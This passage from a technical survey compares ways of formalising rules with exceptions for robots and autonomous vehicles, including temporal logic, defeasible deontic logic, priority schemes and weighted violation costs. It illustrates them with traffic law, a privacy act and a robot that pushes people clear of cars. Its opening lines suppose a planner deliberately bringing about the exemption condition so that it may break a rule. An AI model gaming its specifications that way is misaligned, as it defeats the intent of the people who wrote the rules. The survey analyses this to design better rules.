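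This requires no malice, because a planner that searches for the fastest trajectory satisfying a formula will treat *exempt* as one more condition it can bring about. Adding a separate rule against putting people in danger is better than narrowing the exception to dangers the robot did not cause. Under the narrower exception, a robot that had caused the danger would have to leave the person in front of the car. D'Amato and colleagues' point about vehicles applies here: the rescue should go ahead, whoever caused the danger. With the separate rule, the delivery robot commits a violation when it edges forward, and the later push remains exempt. Whether the robot put someone in danger again depends on what would otherwise have happened, so the separate rule needs the predictive model too.

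An exception can be even easier to obtain. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) encodes parts of the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. Under rule 171, drivers at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line must stop before crossing the line. The encoded version adds the condition that the vehicle has no exception, and lists two kinds of exception. One covers emergency vehicles, and the other covers any vehicle with a justification, which the vehicle itself supplies as a fact when it joins the simulation.

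On its own, that second clause would allow anything. Sartor and Wyner include it because they think nobody can list all abnormal situations in advance. A separate program, the validator, checks afterwards whether the justification was good enough. Vehicles also start with a stock of penalty points and lose some for each confirmed violation, which makes them less likely to break rules later. Society treats human drivers in roughly the same way. However, the formula no longer determines which violations are justified, and the check comes after the vehicle has acted.

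### Exceptions in traffic law

Traffic rules are where researchers have tried hardest to write exceptions down. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start from the German rule that a vehicle at a red light must stop before the stop line:

$$G((\mathit{intersection} \wedge \mathit{red}) \rightarrow (\mathit{line\ ahead} \wedge \mathit{stopped}))$$

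They then add an exception for a driver who has to make way for an ambulance or another priority vehicle:

$$G((\mathit{intersection} \wedge \mathit{red}) \rightarrow (\mathit{line\ ahead} \wedge \mathit{stopped}) \vee (\mathit{priority\ vehicle\ behind} \wedge \mathit{cross\ line}))$$

Each label is defined in terms of sensor data. "Stopped" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, and "ahead" means in the same lane and within one metre. "Behind" is defined similarly, and if it uses the same one-metre threshold, the car may not move until the ambulance is within a metre of it. For brevity, the formula omits a check that the ambulance has its siren or blue light on. It also doesn't require the junction to be clear before the car crosses the line, so a reckless crossing would satisfy it.

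Manas and Paschke tested this exception and one other, which requires a car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing even though the light is green. They took driving scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection, and altered the car's path by hand to create cases where it ignored the exception. In one altered case, the car stays behind the line and the ambulance hits it. They call this a violation because the car had a duty to give way. But the formula is true, because the car was stopped with the line ahead of it.

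Adding an alternative to a rule with "or" only permits that alternative, whereas the law on ambulances imposes a duty. Expressing the duty takes two rules with separate conditions. One requires the car to stop at a red light when no priority vehicle is behind it, and the other requires it to cross when there is one. The robot's exception clause also only permits the push, and the reason to push comes entirely from rule 2.

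The tests also assumed that the system correctly detected when an exception applied. Checking one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, more than twice the time the robot has. Manas and Paschke suggest running the check only when something like a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) instead handles the breach and the exception separately. Simulated cameras record a "potential violation" whenever a vehicle moves through a red light, whatever the reason. A validator then checks whether the vehicle had permission. The violation is "punishable" if an ordinary car ran the light and "mitigated" if an ambulance did. "Mitigated" suggests that the ambulance did wrong but had an excuse, whereas the program applies the word exactly when the rules permitted the action all along. In the terms used for the push, the ambulance has an exception.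 The camera's record is still kept, and a robot could keep a similar record of exempt pushes for whoever has to explain them.

#### How the lists grow

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. Drivers must not cross it to overtake, to turn left into a driveway or to pass a vehicle waiting to turn left. They must not cross it to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence, even though German criminal procedure gives people some power to stop offenders. They may cross it if it marks the edge of the carriageway, but not to park on the verge beyond a left-hand edge line. No part of a vehicle may stick out over a centre line, and neither may its load unless it is properly stowed, would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger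 oncoming traffic. One rule lets drivers cross the line "in exceptional cases" without specifying which cases.

The length of such a list is the smaller problem. If $n$ exceptions are independent of one another, the formula needs only $n$ extra terms. But exceptions have exceptions. The robot may push someone out of a car's path, unless they are standing beside a drop, unless the drop is only a kerb. Written out, the exemption becomes

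$$\mathit{car} \wedge \neg(\mathit{drop} \wedge \neg \mathit{kerb})$$

and every further condition has to go in at the right depth. Somebody also has to check what happens when several conditions hold together. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

Zin and colleagues tried to automate the translation with the language model GPT-4.1. A prompt that led the model through four steps, including a description of the road scene, produced correct Prolog code for 15 of the 20 rules. Two simpler prompts produced correct code for 12 and 11. The model usually captured individual "unless" clauses but did not consistently identify which rule takes precedence when two conflict. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and current models are far stronger, so the success rate has probably risen. Precedence is harder to determine, because the text of a rule often does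 not settle it and a court has to decide.

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, found that most work covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals. They consider it an open problem to encode even one country's whole code and keep it up to date. They also worry about rare situations in which several obscure rules interact.

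### The dispute over whether LTL can express norms

Governatori's fictional privacy act is a small example of exceptions that interact. Let $A$ stand for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it before anyone has looked at it, $C$ for having a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information. The act has three sections:

1. $A$ is forbidden without $C$.
2. If someone illegally does $A$, then doing $B$ is a defence.
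3. $D$ is forbidden unless $A$ is permitted.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day, realises its mistake, and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 gives it a defence for collecting the personal information. But it never had permission to collect that information, so section 3 forbade it to collect the medical information, and it has no defence for doing so. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, from company lawyers to high court judges, and all of them agreed.

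Besides translating prohibition as "always not" and permission as "eventually", Governatori adds an operator $\otimes$ to handle the defence. The formula $\varphi \otimes \psi$ is true if $\varphi$ always holds, or if $\varphi$ fails at some moment and $\psi$ holds then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

- N1: $\neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B)$. Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it.
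- N2: $C \rightarrow F A$. With a court order, collecting it is permitted.
- N3: $G \neg A \rightarrow G \neg D$. If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- N4: $F A \rightarrow F D$. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

The company's trajectory satisfies every formula even though the company has broken the law. In this trajectory, $A$ and $D$ are true at time 1, $B$ is true at time 2, and $C$ is never true. N1 holds because $B$ follows $A$. N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 is an "if" statement, and it holds because its condition, "always not $A$", is false once the company collects personal information. N4 holds because both $A$ and $D$ occur.

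Alechina and colleagues trace the problem to the meaning of the formulas, which introduce three provisions that are not in the act. N2 requires anyone with a court order to collect personal information at some point. N3 removes every restriction on medical information as soon as someone collects personal information, legally or not. N4 requires anyone who collects personal information to collect medical information too.

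They replace the four formulas with three that sort trajectories into classes:

- Fully compliant: $G(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D))$. At every moment there is either a court order or no collection of any kind.
- Weakly compliant: $F(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge G((\neg C \wedge A) \rightarrow F B) \wedge G(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$. Someone illegally collects personal information at least once, destruction follows every time, and nobody illegally collects medical information.
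- Violating: $F(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg F B)))$. At some moment without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody ever destroys.

The company's trajectory has $D$ without $C$ at time 1, so it is correctly classed as violating. Every trajectory falls into exactly one class. If a trajectory is not violating, then nobody collects medical information without an order, and destruction follows every illegal collection of personal information. Such a trajectory is weakly compliant if any illegal collection of personal information took place, and fully compliant otherwise.

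The new formulas are also stricter than $\otimes$, which is true as soon as one violation has been compensated for. A company that destroys the first data it collects illegally but keeps a later collection satisfies N1 at time 1 but violates Alechina and colleagues' third formula. They acknowledge, however, that "eventually destroy" has no deadline, so a company could keep the data for twenty years and still claim that it will comply. A time window on "eventually" would fix this.

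#### What a person still has to do

Alechina and colleagues do not provide a way of getting from the act to the formulas. Governatori describes a procedure for a single override:

1. Write the general rule as a conditional. "Never $A$" becomes "if true, then never $A$".
2. Add to its condition the negation of whatever triggers the exception. This gives "if not $C$, then never $A$".

For the robot, the first step turns "no push" into "if true, no push", and the second turns that into "if no car, no push", which is the exception clause this section began with. The "always" operator $G$ has to apply to the whole conditional, as in $G(\neg C \rightarrow \neg A)$. With $\neg C \rightarrow G \neg A$, the condition covers only whether there is a court order now, and if there is none, collection is banned for ever, even after an order arrives. Likewise, the robot could never push anyone if no car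 was coming when it was switched on.

Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that the subject's consent also makes collection legal. The act needs one new phrase, but the three formulas contain $C$ in six places, and each must become "$C$ or consent". A careful author would define a label for "collection is permitted" and change only the definition, but would still have to notice that section 3 depends on the same permission. Noticing such dependencies is easy with three sections, but it is the main part of the work with a traffic code.

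Governatori anticipated this kind of reply. He concedes that one could work out all the trajectories that break no norm and construct formulas to fit them, but calls this useless, because people must first reason about which norms hold and when. He adds that if the formulas come from the system under test, the system will always pass. The second complaint does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, whose formulas come from the act. A planner could use them to reject illegal plans that nobody had thought of. The first complaint is correct, but the work needed to write LTL specifications does not make them useless.

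Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two sides were answering different questions. An *explicit* representation would be an LTL formula that behaves like the statement "$p$ is obligatory when $q$". An *implicit* representation is a formula that is true of exactly the trajectories that comply. They prove that the explicit kind is impossible:

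1. Suppose such a formula exists, and call it $\mathcal{O}$. Take a trajectory that complies with the obligation. Then $\mathcal{O}$ is true of it.
2. The negation of $\mathcal{O}$ should represent "$p$ is not obligatory when $q$", which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trajectory complies with it. The negation of $\mathcal{O}$ is therefore true of the same trajectory, which is a contradiction.

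The proof requires the formula's negation to represent the norm's negation. Governatori's four formulas are meant to meet that requirement, which is why they express permission as "eventually". Alechina and colleagues drop the requirement. An implicit representation of "$p$ is obligatory when $q$" is $G(q \rightarrow p)$, and its negation means that somebody broke the rule.

Engesser and Ciabattoni instead keep norms as separate statements. They consider the ordinary logical "if ... then" inadequate for conditional norms, and let the designer state directly that something is obligatory or forbidden under a condition. A norm can also depend on another norm. For example, a rule can say that smoking should be forbidden if drinking is forbidden. Section 3 of the privacy act has this form, and a designer using LTL has to paraphrase it.

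#### Letting a program find the exceptions

Neufeld and colleagues also automate much of the work that Alechina and colleagues leave to a person. Their program converts norms written in defeasible deontic logic, in which some rules can defeat others, into an LTL formula. For every possible set of labels, it uses a theorem prover to determine what is obligatory in a state with those labels, and marks the state as bad if any of those obligations is unmet. The formula requires the agent to always avoid the bad states.

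Give the program a ban on pushing and a permission to push when a car is coming. There are four cases:

| Labels true in the state | Is "no push" obligatory? | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no |
| car | no | no |
| push | yes | yes |
| push, car | no | no |

The formula should be $G \neg(\mathit{push} \wedge \neg \mathit{car})$, which is the exception clause again. The published version lists only the labels that are true in a bad state. Here that would give $G \neg \mathit{push}$ and forbid the rescue, so the formula needs to include the false labels too. The prover handles conflicting norms in the same way, suspending the lower-priority norm while the higher-priority one is in force. A person still has to write the norms and priorities, but no longer has to trace their consequences. The number of cases doubles with each label, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the program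 needs to run only once, before the agent is trained.

Actions are also difficult to express, because the labels describe states. The program has to describe an action by what is true before and after it. In a computer game that Neufeld and colleagues built to test their method, a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest. One rule forbids cutting down a tree while already carrying wood, and the formula describes cutting as "at a tree now, at cut wood next". Walking from a tree to cut wood in the neighbouring cell fits the same description, so a merchant who is carrying wood may not do that either. Similarly, if a robot's rule against pushing people described pushing as "person here now, person a metre away next", the robot would violate it whenever someone stepped aside by themselves.

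### Obligations that arise from a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because someone has violated another obligation. The standard example in deontic logic is James Forrester's "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, and if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. For the robot, let the first obligation be not to push anyone without an exemption, and let the second be to help up anyone it has wrongly pushed. There are three kinds of trajectory, and most people would rank them in this order:

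| Trajectory | Fully compliant | Weakly compliant |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongful push | yes | yes |
| Wrongful push, then help | no | yes |
| Wrongful push, no help | no | no |

A single LTL formula is true or false, so it can divide this list in only one place. Neufeld and colleagues prove that either choice makes one of the two obligations redundant. If the formula demands full compliance, the robot never wrongly pushes anyone, and the obligation to help never comes into play. Deleting it leaves an equivalent formula. If the formula demands only weak compliance, it reduces to "always, if wrongful push, then eventually help", and the ban on pushing has disappeared. The robot may shove whomever it likes as long as it helps them up. (The second result has an exception for cases in which some further norm depends on the first obligation.)

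Weak compliance is reasonable for the privacy act, where destroying the information is a legal defence, but it fits the gentle murder poorly, because killing gently does not make murder acceptable. Governatori separates the two cases by calling obligations like the one in the privacy act *compensatory*. His definition also requires an actual violation, whereas the usual form of a contrary-to-duty obligation, "if not $p$, then $q$ is obligatory", requires only that $p$ is false. Under the usual form, a company would have to destroy information that a court had ordered it to collect.

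This distinction affects what the robot must do after a justified push. An exempt push violates nothing, so it triggers no compensatory obligation. If we still want the robot to help the person up and report the injury, the push itself has to trigger the duty, as in $G(\mathit{push} \rightarrow F\, \mathit{help})$. This rule produces the right conduct after a rescue, but it also requires the robot to help the rugby player after every tackle unless we add an exception for consent.

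The merchant game shows how losing the obligation affects an agent's behaviour. In one version, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas, and if bandits attack, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The full-compliance formula reduces to "never be in a dangerous area", so the merchant cannot leave its home area, because every way out leads through danger. Neufeld and colleagues then removed the obligation to avoid danger to get a formula for weak compliance. The best path under that formula runs through both dangerous areas on the map, including one the merchant could have avoided. They picked these paths by hand from those the formulas allow, because the shielding software they intended to use was still under development.

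They also ran the game with an earlier system, a "normative supervisor", which calls the theorem prover at each step instead of following a fixed formula. When no available action complies with every norm, it allows the least bad ones. It checks only for immediate violations, so it cannot steer the merchant away from violations several moves ahead, and calling the prover during play takes time. But it handled both obligations as intended, which neither formula could do.

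## Rules that other rules can defeat

An exception clause changes the text of the ban on pushing, whereas defeasible deontic logic keeps the ban in its short form and puts each exception in a separate rule that can defeat it. The philosopher Donald Nute began developing the underlying defeasible logic in the 1980s, and Governatori and others later added obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Neufeld and colleagues' program translates defeasible deontic logic into LTL.

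### What it takes to prove a conclusion

A set of rules in this logic has five kinds of ingredient:

- Facts describe the case at hand, such as "a car is about to hit the person".
- Strict rules, written with $\rightarrow$, hold without exception. "A tackle is a push" is a strict rule.
- Defeasible rules, written with $\Rightarrow$, hold unless another applicable rule defeats them.
- Defeaters, written with $\leadsto$, can block a conclusion but can never prove one.
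- The superiority relation, written with $>$, lists which rule wins when two rules conflict.

Conclusions can be labelled $[O]$ for obligatory, $[F]$ for forbidden or $[P]$ for permitted. $[F]\,\mathit{push}$ and $[P]\,\mathit{push}$ are opposites, so any rule for one opposes the other.

A conclusion is provable if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it must meet three conditions:

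1. Its opposite does not follow from the facts and strict rules alone.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule for it is applicable, which means that everything in the rule's "if" part is itself provable.
3. Every rule for the opposite, including defeaters, either is not applicable or loses to an applicable strict or defeasible rule on the conclusion's side that is superior to it.

The rule that beats an opponent need not be the one that supports the conclusion in the first place. This helps with exceptions to exceptions. The case of the drop that is only a kerb needed nested brackets as a single formula, but here it takes four short rules:

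- *Ban*: $\Rightarrow [F]\,\mathit{push}$
- *Rescue*: $\mathit{danger} \Rightarrow [P]\,\mathit{push}$
- *Drop*: $\mathit{drop} \Rightarrow [F]\,\mathit{push}$
- *Kerb*: $\mathit{danger}, \mathit{kerb} \Rightarrow [P]\,\mathit{push}$

The superiority relation is *rescue* > *ban*, *drop* > *rescue* and *kerb* > *drop*. If there is danger and the drop is a kerb, the push is permitted because *rescue* beats *ban* and *kerb* beats *drop*. Neither permission beats both prohibitions by itself.

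### Adding and removing facts

Now suppose the robot should not push if a shout would be enough. We keep *ban* and *rescue*, leave out the drop and the kerb, and add a defeater and two rules about shouting:

- *Shout*: $\mathit{shout\ enough} \leadsto [F]\,\mathit{push}$
- *Time*: $\mathit{time\ to\ shout} \Rightarrow \mathit{shout\ enough}$
- *Headphones*: $\mathit{headphones} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{shout\ enough}$, with *headphones* > *time*

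Suppose the only fact is *danger*. *Rescue* is applicable and supports the permission. *Ban* opposes the permission, but *rescue* is superior to it. *Shout* is not applicable because nothing shows that a shout would be enough. The push is therefore permitted. The prohibition is not provable because *rescue* opposes it and no rule for the prohibition is superior to *rescue*.

| Facts | Is "push is forbidden" provable? | Is "push is permitted" provable? |
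|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no |
| danger | no | yes |
| danger, time to shout | no | no |
| danger, time to shout, headphones | no | yes |
| time to shout, headphones | yes | no |

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. In this example, however, the permission disappears when there is time to shout, comes back if the person is wearing headphones, and disappears again once the car has gone.

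In the third row, the logic gives no verdict. The defeater blocks the permission, but *rescue* still blocks the prohibition because a defeater is not allowed to beat *rescue*. If the robot's software allows whatever is not provably forbidden, the robot may push someone when a shout would do. We can avoid this by making *shout* a defeasible rule superior to *rescue*, which makes the push forbidden again. A defeater is suitable only if the software treats the lack of a verdict as a prohibition.

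The logic also draws no conclusion when evidence conflicts and neither source has priority. If the camera indicates a car, the radar indicates none, and nobody has ranked the two sensors, *danger* is not provable. *Rescue* is then not applicable, so the ban stands and the robot waits, however high the stakes.

### Queensland's overtaking rules

The most thorough application to driving is an encoding of the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, show how it works on rule 140, which forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely:

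- *r140*: $\Rightarrow [F]\,\mathit{overtake}$
- *r140exc*: $\mathit{clear\ view}, \mathit{can\ safely\ overtake} \Rightarrow [P]\,\mathit{overtake}$
- *r140exc* > *r140*

A person translates the legal text into the logic by hand, picking out the simple statements, identifying what the text forbids, requires or permits, and putting each provision in "if ... then" form. A program called Turnip then derives the conclusions.

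The facts come from a driving simulator, which records every vehicle's position, speed and signals every 0.05 seconds. An 11.1-second overtaking manoeuvre produces 222 records. Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote 694 database queries to determine which statements are true in each record. Some statements are simple, such as whether the road has more than one lane. Others, such as "can safely overtake", need formulas for safe distances and lane changes from traffic research.

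*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, considers whether an automated car may pass a long vehicle that is turning right and displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. Five rules apply, with 38 simple statements in total. At one moment the facts include "can safely overtake" but not "clear view", and Turnip derives that overtaking on the right is forbidden. When the researchers add "clear view", it derives that overtaking is permitted.

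They compared the program with people on 40 simulated manoeuvres, of which 16 were clearly legal or illegal and 24 were borderline. For example, if the calculated safe distance was 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres made a clear case and a gap of 9 or 11 metres made a borderline one. Eight driving instructors and 24 ordinary drivers watched videos, and ten people judged each manoeuvre. On the clear cases, the participants agreed with the program about legality 84% of the time and about the reasons 86% of the time. On the borderline cases, both figures were about 59%.

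Bhuiyan and colleagues had expected about 50% agreement on borderline cases and regard the results as promising. But the figures mostly measure how well the queries match drivers' judgement. For rule 140, an ordinary exception clause with the same queries would have given the same verdicts. The practical advantage of the logic is that the encoding follows the structure of the statute, so an amendment usually means adding a rule and stating which rules it defeats. The system did not run in real time, and the group did not measure its computing speed.

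### Deciding which rule wins

#### Specificity

Sometimes the rules themselves suggest which should win. If one says not to eat with your fingers and another says to eat asparagus with your fingers, the rule about asparagus wins because it is more specific. A rule that you should put your napkin on your lap still applies, because nothing about asparagus conflicts with it. John Horty used this example in 1993, and Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, takes it up again. In Parent's definition, an obligation overrides another if:

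1. nobody can fulfil both;
2. its condition implies the other's condition, but not the other way round; and
3. its condition is compatible with fulfilling the other obligation.

The last requirement deals with the gentle murder. "If you kill, kill gently" has a narrower condition than "do not kill", and you cannot both kill gently and not kill. Without the last requirement, the gentle-killing rule would therefore override the ban for anyone who kills. The requirement prevents this because the rule's condition, that you kill, is incompatible with obeying the ban.

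Preferring the more specific rule can also be a mistake under any such definition, because a narrow rule may be unimportant. "If you are late and someone is in your way, push past them" is more specific than "do not push people", but a robot should not follow it. Often neither of two conflicting rules is more specific. "Never push a wheelchair user" and "push people out of the path of cars" both apply when a car is heading for a wheelchair user, but neither condition implies the other, so specificity cannot determine what the robot should do.

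A further problem arises in logics that rank possible situations from best to worst, where something is obligatory if it happens in all the best ones. Suppose the robot ought not to tackle people, but ought to tackle a rugby player who asks for it in training. Nobody is tackled in the best situations overall, but the player is tackled in the best situations that include a request. So none of the best situations overall includes a request, which means that players ought not to ask and the exceptional case is itself forbidden. An alternative ranking avoids this but loses the general ban on tackling, so it is no longer clear which rule an unrequested tackle violates.

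Parent avoids both results with two rankings. One orders situations by how normal they are, using statements such as "normally, nobody asks for a tackle". The other orders them by which obligations they violate, and an overridden obligation does not count as violated. To decide whether something is obligatory, we compare only the most normal situations in which it happens with the most normal ones in which it does not. The ban on tackling survives because normally nobody asks for a tackle. There is nothing wrong with asking, because a requested tackle is as good as no request and no tackle. However, someone has to supply the statements about what is normal.

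If we treat the rescue as an obligation of this kind, a day when someone is pushed out of a car's path is also as good as a day when no car came. Ross would disagree, since no duty went unmet on the day without a car.

#### Priorities that people state

We can also state the priorities directly instead of relying on specificity. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does this in answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy a program. Each obligation gets a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of unmet obligations at the highest level before moving to the next. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to take a child to hospital. Helping the child is at level 3 and dinner is at level 2, so the solver chooses the hospital. The result still includes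 a level 2 penalty for missing dinner, whereas an exception would remove the dinner obligation and add no penalty.

To assign the levels, a person lists which obligations outrank which others. A procedure puts the obligations that don't outrank any others on the bottom level, removes them from the list, and repeats for the next level up. This works only if the list has no cycles. If several minor obligations together matter as much as one major obligation, they have to share a level with it, and the weights then determine how they trade off.

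People can also change priorities by what they say. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built SocialBot, an assistant that learns from its users what it may tell others about them. It treats sharing as forbidden unless the user has allowed it, and resolves conflicting instructions by their scope and order:

- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition.
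- A later prohibition that covers everything in an earlier permission replaces it.
- A prohibition that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

Before SocialBot answers a question, its planner checks that the user permits the answer. The norms only restrict plans, so "you must share this" has the same effect as "you may share this". Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 generated dialogues. In one, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should decline. SocialBot responded correctly in every dialogue. Each dialogue contained only two instructions, both about sharing preferences, so the test mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules.

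This is a good model of how consent changes. If the rugby player says "you may tackle me" and later "don't touch me", the tackle is no longer permitted. But the rules apply in the same way even if someone forced her to say yes. They also cover only one person's instructions at a time. If the person in the road had once said "never touch me", the robot would have to leave them in front of the car.

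#### Arguing about priorities

In the book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty treats a reason as a default rule whose condition holds, and lets other default rules draw conclusions about priority. For the robot, we could write:

- $d_1$: do not push.
- $d_2$: if a car is about to hit someone, push them clear.
- $d_3$: $d_2$ has priority over $d_1$.
- $d_4$: if the car is only crawling, $d_1$ has priority over $d_2$.
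- $d_5$: $d_4$ has priority over $d_3$.

A default is binding if its condition holds, nothing already accepted contradicts it, and no higher-priority default whose condition holds supports the opposite conclusion. An acceptable set of defaults contains exactly those that are binding given the set itself. If the car is fast, $d_3$ gives the rescue priority and the robot should push. If the car is crawling, $d_3$ and $d_4$ conflict, $d_5$ resolves the conflict in favour of $d_4$, and the robot should not push.

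This is closer to how people argue, because someone could challenge a claim about priority such as "a crawling car isn't dangerous enough to justify a shove". But the argument has to stop somewhere, and in this example it stops at $d_5$, which somebody wrote down without further argument.

Horty's theory also lets one default exclude another from consideration. We can add $d_6$: "if the person consents, disregard $d_1$". When $d_6$ applies, $d_1$ is no longer a reason, whatever its priority. If the consent was obtained by fraud, a further default can exclude $d_6$, and the ban $d_1$ counts again.

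#### When nobody has ranked the rules

Suppose one rule requires a robot to push people out of a car's path, another forbids pushing people who are beside a drop, and neither has priority. For a person in both situations, neither conclusion is provable in defeasible deontic logic. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, think this rules out obligations too early. Their logic accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one of the sets obtained by applying as many rules as possible without contradiction. In the example, one set requires the push and another forbids it, so the logic accepts both conclusions and the robot still has to choose between them.

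They also introduce a new way to write exceptions. Each norm has a list of what must and must not follow from the known facts, and the list stays attached to every conclusion drawn from the norm. In one of their examples, a Jewish man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. Keeping the "unless" attached makes it possible to check a conclusion without retracing the whole derivation. A person still has to list the conditions, as with an exception clause.

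### Weighing norms that stay in force

Engesser and Ciabattoni handle exceptions by giving each norm a weight and choosing the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. In their example, an autonomous car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). If both are present, both norms are in force. The car stays put, because violating its duty to make way has the lower weight. To make a specific norm take precedence over a general one, the designer gives the specific norm a higher weight.

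If the car does not know whether there is a cyclist, it assumes the worst case for each option and stays put, even if the lane beside it turns out to be empty. Engesser and Ciabattoni also rewrite the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. It behaves the same way under these norms, but staying put now violates nothing, because the case in which the duty to move right was outweighed has become an exception to that duty.

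Suppose the ban on pushing has weight 1 and the duty to rescue has weight 10. Under the worst-case assumption, a robot that cannot rule out a car pushes the person, because waiting might violate the duty to rescue, which outweighs the ban on pushing. A robot with poor sensors would therefore push a lot of people. With the same doubt, the robot that used defeasible deontic logic stood still. Neither system takes into account how likely the car is.

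Engesser and Ciabattoni can efficiently translate the choice into MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem, when each norm's condition depends only on the agent's beliefs and those beliefs determine what the norms require. They have not yet implemented the translation.

### Outweighed or cancelled

Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, ask how to tell an exception from a violation. Regulations for holiday cottages say that there should be no fence, that a cottage next to a cliff should have a white fence, and that any fence should be white. An inspector finds a white fence. The owner has violated the ban on fences, even though the colour is right, unless the cottage is next to a cliff, in which case the more specific cliff rule overrides the ban. They treat every breach as a violation unless a more specific rule applies in this way, to give offenders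 as few chances as possible to pass off a violation as an exception.

They add that next to a cliff nothing is left of the ban on fences, whereas one of Ross's prima facie duties stays in force when another outweighs it. The approaches above differ in whether they can represent both:

| Approach | Push in front of a car | Tackle with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Permitted, because a superior rule beats the ban | Permitted, because a superior rule beats the ban |
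| Parent | No violation | No violation |
| Hatschka and colleagues | A penalty at the ban's level | No penalty, if consent is an exception |
| Horty | The ban is a reason, but loses | The ban is not a reason |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | A violation with the ban's weight | No violation, if the ban applies only without consent |

Horty's version has the structure that the moral distinction requires, because giving the ban a higher priority than the rescue changes the verdict on the push but not on the tackle. In defeasible deontic logic, a higher-priority ban could beat consent just as it can beat danger. The defeater $\mathit{consent} \leadsto [P]\,\mathit{push}$ partly fixes this by blocking the prohibition without supporting a permission, much like Pollock's undercutting defeaters. But an undercutting defeater targets one particular reason, whereas this one opposes every rule that forbids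 pushing, including *drop*. So *drop* protects a player standing near an edge only if somebody makes it superior to the defeater.

With Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights, the designer has to write consent into the ban's condition, because nobody can violate a permission, so a permission has no weight to set against the ban. Writing it there gives the right record in both cases, but only because the designer has already decided which considerations outweigh the ban and which cancel it.

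### No degrees, and a ranking to supply

The verdicts of defeasible deontic logic have no degrees. Like the simple exception clause, *rescue* permits 400 newtons just as it permits 150. We could add a rule, superior to *rescue*, that forbids a tackle when a push is enough. That rule would distinguish the robot's two options, but a robot that can choose any force between 20 and 400 newtons would need a separate rule for each increment of force.

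The logic also works on symbols, so a separate step must turn continuous movement into statements such as "can safely overtake". With a threshold of 10 metres, gaps of 9.9 and 10.1 metres can lead to opposite verdicts, although the drivers in the Queensland experiment were close to evenly split on such cases. Because each record is judged on its own, the logic can make the ban apply again when the car has gone, but it cannot express a duty to help someone up within a minute. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, uses a version that includes time. That version also lets an obligation name a person in charge other than whoever carries out the action, which would suit a robot whose owner is responsible for its pushes.

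Finally, someone must supply the superiority relation. The twenty German rules about the solid white line form 190 pairs. Most of these never conflict, but someone has to find those that do and decide which rule wins. The language model that translated the rules was least reliable at this step. An entry in the relation also applies regardless of how much harm is involved. Once *rescue* is superior to *ban*, the robot may push someone hard enough to break a wrist to save them from a bruise, if the bruise counts as danger.

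## Weighted costs of violation

A weighted-cost planner multiplies the size of each violation by the weight of the rule violated, adds up the results, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. This lets a bruise count for less than a broken wrist, but someone has to decide how to measure each violation and how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another.

### Turning a violation into a number

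Halder and colleagues measure a violation by the negative part of the STL robustness $\rho$, which is $-\min(0, \rho)$. For the 150-newton push this gives 130, the peak of the violation. We could instead count the violations, add up how long they last, or multiply size by duration.

Suppose the robot could move someone aside in any of three ways, with a constant force during each contact and the usual limit of 20 newtons:

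| Way of moving the person | Number of violations | Total duration | Peak excess | Excess × duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove: 150 N for 0.2 s | 1 | 0.2 s | 130 N | 26 N·s |
| Press: 60 N for 1 s | 1 | 1.0 s | 40 N | 40 N·s |
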